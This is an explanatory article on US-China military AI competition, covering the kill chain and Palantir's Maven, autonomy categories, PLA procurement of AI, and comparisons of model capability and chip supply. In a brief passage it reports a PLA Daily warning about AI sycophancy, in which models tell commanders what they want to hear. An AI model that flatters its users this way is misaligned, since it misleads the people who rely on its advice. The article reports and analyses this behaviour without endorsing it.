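# Military AI competition between the United States and China, and the case for rebuilding US defence around AI

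## What are the United States and China competing over?

The United States and China have the world's two largest defence budgets, and both are building artificial intelligence (AI) into their armed forces. They use it, or plan to use it, to sort intelligence, plan operations, probe computer networks and steer uncrewed aircraft, boats and vehicles. In March 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US spy agencies, called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026).

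The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Communist Party. PLA writers expect "intelligentised warfare", in which AI shapes sensing, command and weapons. The PLA measures itself against the United States, which it calls its "strong enemy", according to the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), an annual report to Congress. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) American officials, in turn, have said that rivals' choices may compel the United States to build autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) records. Scholars use the term "security dilemma" for this pattern, in which one side's precautions alarm the other.

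Much of the competition is about speed. A missile launcher that can drive away in ten minutes is fairly safe from an enemy that needs an hour to identify it and decide who may shoot at it. Both militaries hope that AI will make this process faster.

### The kill chain, and where AI enters it

American doctrine divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The phrase grew out of a prediction by General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff, that it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" came later, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* recounts. Soldiers call the sequence the kill chain, because a failure at any link stops the attack. *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, by Johnson, Green and colleagues,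 makes this point and then splits the six steps into 28 smaller functions that AI might support.

At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, someone reported Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. Commanders re-routed a B-1 bomber at 2:48, and it had struck by 3 p.m. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) uses the strike to argue for a faster kill chain. Some 48 of the 60 minutes passed before the bomber turned, so a faster aircraft would have saved little time. Speed in the later steps of the kill chain also does not correct a mistake in the first two. Saddam survived the strike, and American soldiers captured him that December.

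The best-documented AI system in this work is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes it in detail. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines the targeting steps it fits into.

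In the find step, a sensor picks up something that may be a target. The main limit is how much imagery people can review. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, drones sometimes filmed around the clock and nobody looked at the footage. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Computer-vision models, which learn to recognise objects in pictures, now review the images first. Maven draws a yellow box around a possible target, and an analyst checks the label.

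To fix a target, analysts confirm what it is and exactly where it is by matching video against radar, intercepted signals and written reports. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the Maven project, said his people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it before they had such software. Maven puts the sources on one map. The version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024.

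Tracking means following the target as it moves. If the sensors lose it, the team goes back to fixing, and perhaps to finding. Software can help by merging readings that disagree. For example, if radar measures a vehicle's speed at 45 miles an hour and a camera measures 38, the software has to work out whether there is one truck or two. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) uses this example to show what a language model could add. Older software needs a hand-written rule for each pair of sensors, whereas a language model could infer from context that both readings belong to the same truck. Davidovic is describing a likely use, and adds that it is unclear how far militaries have adopted it.

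In the target step, staff choose the effect they want and the weapon to produce it. They estimate the harm to civilians, check the planned strike against the law of war, the rules of engagement (standing orders on when troops may use force) and the no-strike list, and then ask for approval. According to Air Force doctrine, this can be the longest of the six steps. Maven's algorithm proposes and ranks the available aircraft or other weapons, and lets the user compare time to strike, distance and fuel. This speeds up the choice of weapon but helps much less with the legal judgement. Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer, argues in the Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* that software which cannot explain its output is a liability in that judgement, because the commander is accountable for the strike.

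In the engage step, someone confirms that the target is hostile and sends the order to the weapon's operator. A Maven user can do so from the screen that showed the yellow box. In the last step, assessment, sensors record the damage and staff decide whether to strike again. Image analysis can speed this up too, and Crifasi expects it to save both time and munitions.

### The main military uses

Military AI has several uses besides the killer robots that dominate public debate. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public opinion in nine countries, sorts military AI by whether the system takes part in lethal force and how much of the decision people hand to it. Most of the examples below are American because the PLA publishes far less about the systems it has in service.

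Intelligence analysis is the oldest of these uses in Maven. The system labels images and now also includes large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A former technology chief for Maven has said that these models can find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections. One anonymous official said they brought a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The figure, which CSIS repeats from a journalist's book, is best read as an insider's estimate.

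A decision-support system analyses data and recommends actions to a person who decides. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) classes Maven as one of these systems. It reports that in a series of exercises, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, with roughly 20 people instead of more than two thousand. The exercises ended with live fire at practice targets, which do not jam radios or hide as a real enemy might.

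Planning is another possible use for AI. The US Air Force normally spends 72 to 96 hours preparing the order that governs one day of flying, and has as many as five such orders in progress at once. *Beyond Targeting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes decision-support tools for preparing these orders and for resupplying artillery units with ammunition.

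Uncrewed vehicles and autonomous weapons overlap but are not the same. A drone that a pilot flies by radio is uncrewed but has little autonomy. A drone that navigates by itself to photograph a harbour has more autonomy but no weapon. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Its main military attraction is that it can keep working after the enemy has jammed the link to its operator.

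In cyber operations, an AI model that finds flaws in software can help both defenders and attackers. Officials at the National Security Agency, which runs US electronic spying, argued in 2026 that they needed Anthropic's Mythos model to find and patch weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems. They were also testing whether it could break into well-protected foreign networks, according to current and former officials cited in *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026).

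Logistics and office work attract less attention. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the Pentagon was using Maven for supply, readiness and budget data, and that its AI chief said the war with Iran had shown the need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks. An error in a supply forecast doesn't kill anyone directly, but it could leave a force without missiles.

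### How much a person decides

The Pentagon's rule on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, classifies a weapon by the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets. The Congressional Research Service sets out its three categories:

| Usual name | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human in the loop | Selects the target or group of targets | No attack |
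| Human on the loop | Watches, and can halt the attack | The attack goes ahead |
| Human out of the loop | Activates the weapon, then has no further part | The attack goes ahead |

A "fire and forget" missile belongs in the top row because a person picked the target, even though the missile steers itself. The US Navy's Phalanx gun has a human on the loop in its automatic mode, when it fires at incoming missiles while a sailor stands by to stop it. The right-hand column matters most when time is short. A busy or confused operator slows the weapon down if they must approve each shot, but lets it fire if they are only supervising.

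US policy does not ban any of the three. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a 2018 government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term. Judgement can mean deciding when, where and why to use a weapon, without approving each shot. One of the people who updated the directive in 2023 wrote in War on the Rocks that the requirement for a human in the loop is a myth. For the weapons it covers, the directive requires testing and a review by three senior officials before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense may waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities.

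These categories describe the moment of attack, but AI may shape the decision well before that. Davidovic is concerned about agents, which are language models that plan their own steps, use software tools, check the results and try again. A commander might tell one, "we think there's a hostage on one of these trucks, figure out which one". The agent then chooses which cameras to consult, which readings to rely on and when it has enough evidence. A person may still approve what follows, but would be relying on a picture the agent assembled. Davidovic concludes that militaries cannot justify using such agents to fuse data or manage battles where lives are at stake. One objection is that commanders have always relied on pictures their staff put together, though a commander can question a staff officer and hold that officer responsible. The issue matters now because the Pentagon's January 2026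 AI strategy calls for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

### Why Taiwan

Taiwan is a self-governing island about 160 kilometres off the Chinese coast. China claims it as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons and makes no formal promise to fight for it, but American and Chinese planners have to assume it might. Taiwan is also part of the First Island Chain, the line from Japan to the Malay Peninsula that the Department of War identifies as the PLA's current focus. The United States says it aims to keep any country from being able to dominate the region.

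The same report lists four options that Beijing is probably considering. The mildest is coercion short of war, in which cyberattacks and limited strikes accompany political pressure. The PLA could also bombard the island with missiles and aircraft, or blockade its ports and airspace for weeks or months. The most decisive and most dangerous option is an amphibious invasion. The PLA almost certainly lacks enough conventional ships and aircraft to carry the troops, and it has been training with civilian ferries.

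The year 2027 comes up constantly in this debate. The Pentagon's report concludes that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of that year. This is compatible with the US intelligence agencies' judgement in March 2026 that China's leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" (quoted in the Taipei Times, 2026), because the Pentagon's conclusion concerns capability rather than intention. The agencies added that Chinese officials see an invasion as carrying "a high risk of failure", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026).

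AI figures in planning for this war because of the kill chain. Each side would have to find and follow many moving targets at once, including ships crossing the strait, mobile missile launchers and aircraft, while the other jammed its communications. The Pentagon expects the PLA to struggle particularly with the last step, checking damage fast enough to order a second strike.

Taiwan also matters to AI because its factories make the world's most advanced chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* points out that American leadership in AI depends on that supply chain. A war over the island would therefore threaten the industry that US military AI relies on. Taiwan's own armed forces are only starting to adopt AI, according to *Taiwan’s Tech Hurdles Threaten Military Capability and Potential Coalition Defense* (Chao and Bresnick, 2026).

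### How the competition developed to 2025

- November 2014: US Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel launched the search for a Third Offset Strategy, which aimed to use new technology to offset the military gains of China and Russia, as nuclear weapons and then precision weapons had offset Soviet numbers.
- April 2017: Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work, whom Cukor had persuaded to put AI at the centre of that strategy, signed the memo that created Project Maven, as Probasco recounts.
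- July 2017: China's government published a national AI plan with the goal of making the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030.
- July 2019: In a defence white paper, Beijing described "intelligent" warfare as on the horizon and admitted that the PLA still lagged far behind the world's leading militaries.
- March 2021: The US National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up, warned that the country was unprepared for the AI era and urged the Pentagon to be "AI-ready" by 2025.
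- August 2023: Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to counter China's advantage in numbers by fielding thousands of attritable systems, meaning drones and vehicles cheap enough to lose, within two years.
- November 2024: Palantir and Anthropic announced that they would bring the language model Claude to classified US networks, which CSIS describes as a first for a company building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI of the day.

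### Three views of what to do

Those who want to rebuild defence quickly would organise the military, its purchasing and its operations around AI. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg expressed their view in a March 2026 memo, writing that it was "imperative that we invest now". Advocates of selective adoption would use AI for tasks it has been shown to do well and, like Crifasi, keep decisions about lethal force with human commanders. Supporters of restraint want binding limits or a slower race, and about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

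## What is the Chinese military building with AI, and how well does it work?

PLA writers describe the modernisation of their forces in three stages. Mechanisation added engines and armour, informatisation added networks and data, and intelligentisation is now adding AI. The PLA is still working on the last two at the same time. Xi Jinping made intelligentisation a major priority in 2020, according to *Lessons Learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), a study from the Institute for the Study of War. *The Science of Military Strategy* (2020), a PLA doctrinal text, called intelligentisation a "new military revolution".

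### War between systems

The PLA's doctrine of system destruction warfare aims to paralyse an opponent by striking its sensors, communications and command posts. It treats a modern military as a system of interdependent parts. Suppose an American bomber is trying to sink a ship in the Taiwan Strait. A satellite or another aircraft has to find the ship, a radio link has to carry its position to a headquarters, and someone there has to approve the shot. China could try to shoot down the bomber, but jamming the link would stop every bomber that relies on it, at least until the Americans found another way to send the information.

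The PLA would use AI to work out which parts of an enemy's system matter. A large military has thousands of radios, radars and headquarters. Many move, some are decoys, and the owner repairs or replaces what it loses. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) connects this problem to another PLA concept, multi-domain precision warfare. The PLA would gather data from land, sea, air, space and computer networks, use AI to identify weak points in the enemy's system, and strike them quickly and accurately.

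Chinese theorists extend the idea to people through what they call cognitive domain operations, which are attempts to change what an enemy's public, soldiers and leaders believe. If Taiwan's public concluded that resistance was futile, Beijing might not have to invade.

Xi's recent instructions fit this doctrine. On 30 July 2026, he told a Politburo study session that the military should make more use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and develop its information networks, so as to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". According to *Xi Focus* (2026), the account of the session by the state news agency Xinhua, he also asked for rigorous testing under combat-like conditions, stronger loyalty to the party and closer supervision of major projects. "Gradually" suggests that Xi does not think the PLA has such a system yet. The account includes no details of weapons, quantities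 or budgets.

### What the PLA asks industry to build

The most detailed public evidence comes from the requests for proposals that the PLA posts online, each describing a product and inviting companies to bid. Probasco and her co-authors at CSET studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests from January 2023 to December 2024. They used keyword searches and an OpenAI language model to pick these out of a larger set of procurement documents, and the model also translated them into English. They then read a large subset and checked the Chinese text of the requests they analysed. Their paper concentrates on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and mostly leaves robots and autonomous vehicles for later work.

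The figure of 9,000 is based on a broad definition of AI-related requests. The researchers counted any request that might involve AI software, hardware that could support AI, or the collection and labelling of data. They also included virtual-reality equipment and smart manufacturing. They found no request for a major weapons system.

Most of the targeting requests concern the early steps of the kill chain: finding, fixing and tracking. The PLA wants software that combines satellite images, radar, infrared and video, detects camouflaged targets, and helps missiles tell a target from background clutter. A few requests concern the last step, damage assessment, including one for algorithms that would measure structural damage from a drone's panoramic pictures.

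The PLA is paying special attention to the sea. American submarines are harder to detect than Chinese ones and could play a large part in a war over Taiwan. The PLA has asked for AI that recognises vessels by their underwater sound, improves faint sonar returns and helps torpedoes home in on a target. It has also asked for maps of the water's temperature and saltiness, which affect how sound travels, and for recordings of the ocean's ordinary noise. Software that has learned how the sea sounds without a submarine has a better chance of noticing one. The researchers acknowledge that the same data would help fishermen and weather forecasters, but they assume a military purpose because the customer is the PLA.

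The PLA has requested algorithms that work out a satellite's orbit, its orientation and what it might be carrying. The requests are short, and some are ambiguous. The Chinese word for "target" can also mean an object that a sensor detects, and an "algorithm" for calculating orbits may not use AI.

The PLA has requested several decision-support systems for commanders. Some would use news, social media and business data to predict unrest and political tension abroad. It has also requested a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once, over distances of more than 200 miles.

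Several requests concern the cognitive domain. One describes a library of video, sound, images and text in at least ten languages, which operators could use to swap faces in videos and generate false scenes with speech. Another is for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. The PLA also wants tools to detect deepfakes, which suggests it expects to be a target as well.

The cyber requests include software that lures intruders into decoy networks and traces them to their origin. One project would test the strength of encryption methods, apparently including MISTY1, a standard that Japan's government used from 2003 to 2013. The CSET researchers suspect that the PLA wants to read messages it has already intercepted as well as new ones.

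The PLA may intend some of the surveillance for its own soldiers. One request is for a tool that could recover deleted phone data and search payment records for signs of gambling. Another is for software to screen the online activity of thousands of people. Gamblers with debts are easy to blackmail, and the PLA seems to regard them as a security risk.

The notices are good evidence of what the PLA wants, because there are thousands of them, they are specific, and the PLA wrote them to obtain products. They do not show that a company delivered anything, that the product worked, or that a unit adopted it. Many have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests trials with modest expectations. The sample leaves out classified purchases, so it may understate the PLA's most advanced work. The researchers did not count requests by purpose, so their claim that the PLA emphasises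 the sea and space is based on their reading of the documents. Outsiders would have trouble checking that claim, because the notices are no longer online and the paper does not cite them individually.

### Buying from civilian companies

China's state-owned defence conglomerates have struggled to develop military AI, so Beijing is drawing civilian companies and universities into defence work under a policy called military-civil fusion. Contract awards are better evidence than procurement requests that this policy is having some effect, because an award means the PLA has chosen a supplier. CSET found 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, an average of fewer than two each, which suggests the PLA was spreading them widely.

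The system has its own obstacles. Many requests require bidders to have operated for at least three years, which shuts out the newest companies. The PLA makes exceptions, and has asked for models from DeepSeek, which was founded only in 2023. In July 2024 a resolution of the party's Central Committee called for both reforms to encourage military-civil fusion and more investigations into collusion between the public and private sectors.

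Asia Society's *PLA Watch* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the PLA suspended four universities, including Harbin Institute of Technology and Beijing Institute of Technology, for coordinating their bids on two research projects. The suspension applied to procurement in the Central Theater Command, one of the PLA's regional headquarters. When a notice appears to show several institutions competing for a project, they may therefore have agreed on the winner in advance.

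### Chinese models and American ones

The notices from 2023 and 2024 are already old by the standards of AI. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published newer ones in November 2026, in a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the numbers the model learned in training, so a military can run it on a network with no connection to the internet. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the main PLA notices in the report:

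- October 2024: the PLA sought GLM models, made by the Beijing company Zhipu, to run on a military office network.
- January 2026: it sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that would support development with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.
- May 2026: it asked for comments on a project to develop software and AI agents with DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax models, all on an isolated internal network.
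- 2 July 2026: it wanted DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records and assist with clinical decisions.
- 10 July 2026: it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a training ground for computer attack and defence, where the model was to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

The July notice about the cyber range is the most worrying, but it is still a request for training equipment. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. A notice that names a model also does not prove that the model's developer helped, because anyone can download the model without asking.

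In one case the committees allege closer contact, reporting that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. They have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the unit and the company, but do not say what the visitors discussed. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology judged Zhipu's newest model the most capable open-weight model so far for cyber operations.

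*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) says the report focuses on American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, that build Chinese models into their products. The PLA is a secondary subject. The two Republican chairmen compare these models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Evidence that the PLA likes the same models helps their case, so they have a reason to emphasise the most alarming notices. But the PLA issued the notices, and CSET had separately found PLA requests for DeepSeek.

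PLA researchers have used American models too. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports on a review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents by Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. Most of the work involves distillation, which means training a smaller model on a more powerful model's answers. The smaller model costs less to run and can work inside a closed military network. Sunny Cheung, who analysed over 60 of the papers for Jamestown, said that researchers were copying the models' reasoning steps as well as their answers, because reasoning is harder to teach.

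Researchers from PLA Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, wanted AI help with sensitive military source code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. So they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code and then trained a Chinese model on the summaries. A team at the North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate examples for a system that monitors social media.

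These papers show that researchers with military links could use American models, even though Anthropic does not offer commercial access in China. They are weaker evidence that these models have helped China build weapons. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku were small or old models by 2026, and the published experiments may never have led to a system in service. Distillation is also common in the AI industry, and a researcher can distil a Chinese model just as well as an American one. The Chinese government rejects the accusation of improper copying and says that American companies do the same.

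The PLA depends more directly on American hardware. CSET found PLA requests for chips designed by Nvidia and AMD, and Probasco and colleagues conclude that looser US export controls would make the PLA's work easier.

### From the parade to the field

China's most visible military AI is in its uncrewed vehicles. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA showed uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and combat aircraft meant to fly alongside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Observers at a parade can see that a vehicle, or at least its outer shell, exists, but they can learn little about the software, where the AI would be.

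The table separates the stages between a parade and a working weapon.

| Stage | Public evidence | What remains unclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Displayed | The uncrewed vehicles and aircraft at the 2025 parade | How much they can do without an operator |
| Requested | Software to control more than 80 aircraft; over 250 drones for one security project | Whether any company delivered them |
| Bought | 2,857 AI-related contract awards in 2023 and 2024 | How many were for drones |
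| Tested | Software that recognised targets during simulated operations with drones, ships and uncrewed submarines | How it performs against an enemy that jams and hides |
| Fielded | The PLA's statement that several of its weapon platforms, including uncrewed ones, use AI | How many, and what the AI does |

In the test in the table, researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences used distillation to make a target-recognition model small enough for the modest computers that troops carry into the field. In a 2024 paper, researchers at the National University of Defence Technology also shrank an image-processing model, so that a drone could analyse its own video for navigation and targeting after losing contact with its operator.

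According to ISW, the PLA had invested heavily in large reconnaissance drones and in swarms, which are groups of drones that coordinate with one another, before the war in Ukraine. Many drones have little autonomy, though, so the size of China's drone fleet is a poor guide to how much AI is in it.

In its most recent annual report on China, from December 2025, the Pentagon concludes that the PLA has tried to apply what it saw of autonomous platforms and satellite communications in the Ukraine war to its training and the make-up of its forces. The Pentagon also judges that China is speeding up its development of military AI. According to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025), the report found that China has been catching up with the United States in generative AI.

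The Pentagon's report is worth taking seriously because American intelligence agencies can see things that outside researchers cannot. But the department also has an interest in making the PLA look formidable, because it asks Congress for money and Congress reads the report. In 2025 it had a diplomatic interest in softer wording as well. In the preface, it calls relations with Beijing stronger than they have been in many years and denies any wish to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate China".

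### Why the PLA doubts itself

Chinese officers and engineers have been fairly open about the PLA's problems. CSET's *China’s Military AI Roadblocks* examined 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics. Many of these writers saw AI as a chance to catch up with or overtake the United States, but worried that the PLA was behind in developing and fielding it. China's AI industry has improved a great deal since then, but this helps more with the models than with the military's own problems.

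A lack of data is one such difficulty. A model that recognises enemy submarines needs recordings of enemy submarines, and commercial AI companies do not have any. The PLA still seems to be collecting basic data. Most of its space-monitoring requests that CSET found were for data that could train AI later, and many of the underwater projects would first establish what normal conditions look like. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so it has data from exercises but no recent data on how its own forces behave in combat.

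The PLA calls this lack of experience "peace disease". *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a CSIS study, draws on documents and interviews with military personnel from the United States, Taiwan, Japan, India, Australia and the Philippines who had dealt with the PLA directly. It concludes that the PLA has improved in almost every area but could still perform poorly in a major war. One likely weakness is dynamic targeting, which means quickly finding, attacking and assessing targets that were not in the original plan. The PLA has requested a lot of AI for this task. The interviewees have watched the PLA in peacetime, often from the other side of a dispute, so they may have missed capabilities that it does not display.

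Corruption could spoil the data the PLA does have. Jones and colleagues list falsified training certificates, fabricated maintenance records and defective equipment. A planning system that relies on such false records will send unprepared units into battle. Better software would not solve this, because false entries would look like real ones. Xi's call in July 2026 for closer supervision of major projects indicates that the leadership still regards corruption as a problem.

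The campaign against corruption has also caused problems. Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, highlights the Pentagon's evidence that generals and admirals have been widely removed, including some removals not previously public. The purges reached the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. Jones and colleagues say it isn't clear whether the replacements are better commanders or simply more loyal ones.

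A newer concern is AI sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users even when the users are wrong. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that an article published on 9 June 2026 in *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, called sycophancy a "severe threat" to command decisions, intelligence and wargaming. Part of the cause is training on human feedback, because people tend to give higher ratings to answers they like. A commander who favours a landing in the north of an island might ask a model to compare the options and receive a well-written case for the north.

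Every military that uses chatbots has this problem. It could be worse in the PLA if officers are afraid to contradict their superiors, because then neither the staff nor the software will object to a bad plan. The article is also evidence that the PLA uses generative AI. It describes the technology as moving rapidly into military decision-making, and there would be little reason to print the warning if nobody in the PLA used chatbots.

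Command is perhaps the hardest of these problems. PLA units have both a military commander and a political commissar, who represents the party. Jones and colleagues expect this arrangement to slow decisions in wartime and discourage initiative. According to RAND (2025), leaders accept such drawbacks when they fear a coup. They promote loyal officers over able ones, divide authority and keep control at the top, and the more they do this, the worse their armies tend to fight.

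The PLA's leaders lack confidence in their officers' judgement, which Probasco and colleagues think is one reason the PLA wants decision-support systems. Software could give an inexperienced officer better options. It could also let a distant headquarters make more of the decisions itself, as with the system for controlling 80 aircraft. Centralising decisions in this way would suit the Communist Party, which dislikes delegating, but it would also make the PLA more dependent on its communications networks. Jones and colleagues recommend that the United States attack those networks in a war, partly to cause confusion between commanders and commissars.

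Specialists disagree about how much all this matters. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (Tirk, 2026) describes sceptics who believe that the PLA cannot overcome its culture and organisation, or that its real purpose is to keep the party in power. Tirk holds the view stated in the title. The sceptics have good evidence about the PLA's habits, but a military that is bad at improvising can still be dangerous in a war it has planned for years, since a missile strike on a known airbase, for example, requires little initiative from junior officers.

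AI would help the PLA most after its plan has failed and its radio links are down, because a drone that chooses its own targets could carry on without orders. But the PLA would have to let a machine make decisions that it hesitates to leave to its own officers, and Beijing has repeatedly said that AI should not replace people in battlefield decisions.

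## Who is ahead in AI, and does a lead in models become a military lead?

The PLA doubts its officers and its data more than the quality of Chinese AI, which is close to the best in the world. American companies still build the strongest models, leading by roughly four to eight months in most tests from 2026, and they have far more computing power. China makes many more small drones than the United States, and most of their parts. It is less clear which military is adopting AI faster, though the American military has more experience using it in war.

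A few months' lead in models probably matters little for weapons that take years to field, but it could matter a great deal in cyber operations, where a small team can start using a new model the day it arrives.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The most often quoted figure for the US lead over China in AI models is 2.7 percent. It comes from Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and compares scores on the Arena leaderboard in March 2026. On Arena, a person types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the person votes for the better answer. The votes produce scores like chess Elo ratings, in which beating a strong opponent earns more points than beating a weak one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464.

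Only the difference between two such scores is meaningful. In the standard Elo formula, a model that is *d* points ahead should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of its comparisons. With a gap of 39 points, voters would prefer the American answer 55.6 percent of the time, or about five times out of nine. The 2.7 percent figure is 39 divided by 1,464, so it depends on where the scale starts. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would shrink to 1.6 percent, but the American model would win just as often.

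Newer percentages have the same weakness. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June, after it averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. Stanford HAI had it in the low single digits for much of that year, so the two cannot be measuring the same thing. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, gave a figure of around 3 percent.

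Arena also has little to do with combat. Its voters choose the answer they like, which may not be the correct one, and Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that a high ranking partly reflects tuning to the platform. Many military models aren't chatbots, and a targeting officer needs a model that copes with blurred images, false data and a broken radio link.

A more useful measure is how long ago the best American model was as capable as a Chinese model is now. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own tests had put it only two months behind. The gap depended heavily on the task, as a comparison with OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 shows.

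| Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing faults in public software | 81% | 74% |
| Rewriting programs in another computer language | 78% | 44% |
| Difficult hacking puzzles | 71% | 32% |

(CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from part of the test.) The models now score about the same in mathematics contests, but they differ on long technical jobs. CAISI also combines its results into one score, on the same kind of scale as Arena's, and GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 by 460 points. That gap implies that DeepSeek V4 would succeed about once in 15 attempts on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time.

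CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the controls on chip exports to China, so it is not a neutral judge. But it committed to its tests before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which of its own results to publish. Two of CAISI's tests also use questions that are not public, which makes them hard to train on.

Other measurements point to a similar gap. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, matched an American model from the previous December. The research group Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. It also estimates that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, have trailed closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

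These tests cover only public models. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief (2026), a national security news site, that China also runs models it has not released. American companies hold models back too, so the real gap may be smaller or larger.

### Chips and computing power

Developers need specialised chips to train and run AI models, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found about 75 percent of the computing power in its sample in the United States and 15 percent in China. The sample covered only a fraction of the world's total, and the figures are now more than a year old.

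A count by location also misses the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that one firm ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to stop this by requiring licences for large amounts of overseas computing power.

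The export controls have made computing power scarce for Chinese developers. People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the company expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Zhipu had planned a November release for a model with about three trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. It missed that date, and the new rule could push the release into 2027. These accounts are anonymous but plausible, because a company with plenty of chips at home would not need to rent them in Malaysia.

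The controls have not stopped Chinese companies from keeping up. In February 2025, more than two years after the first restrictions, DeepSeek-R1 came within five Arena points of the best American model. Chinese developers have learned to get more out of limited resources. In late November, Zhipu released a smaller model, with 750 billion parameters, and says that a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. This does not prove that the controls failed, because nobody knows how small the gap would be without them.

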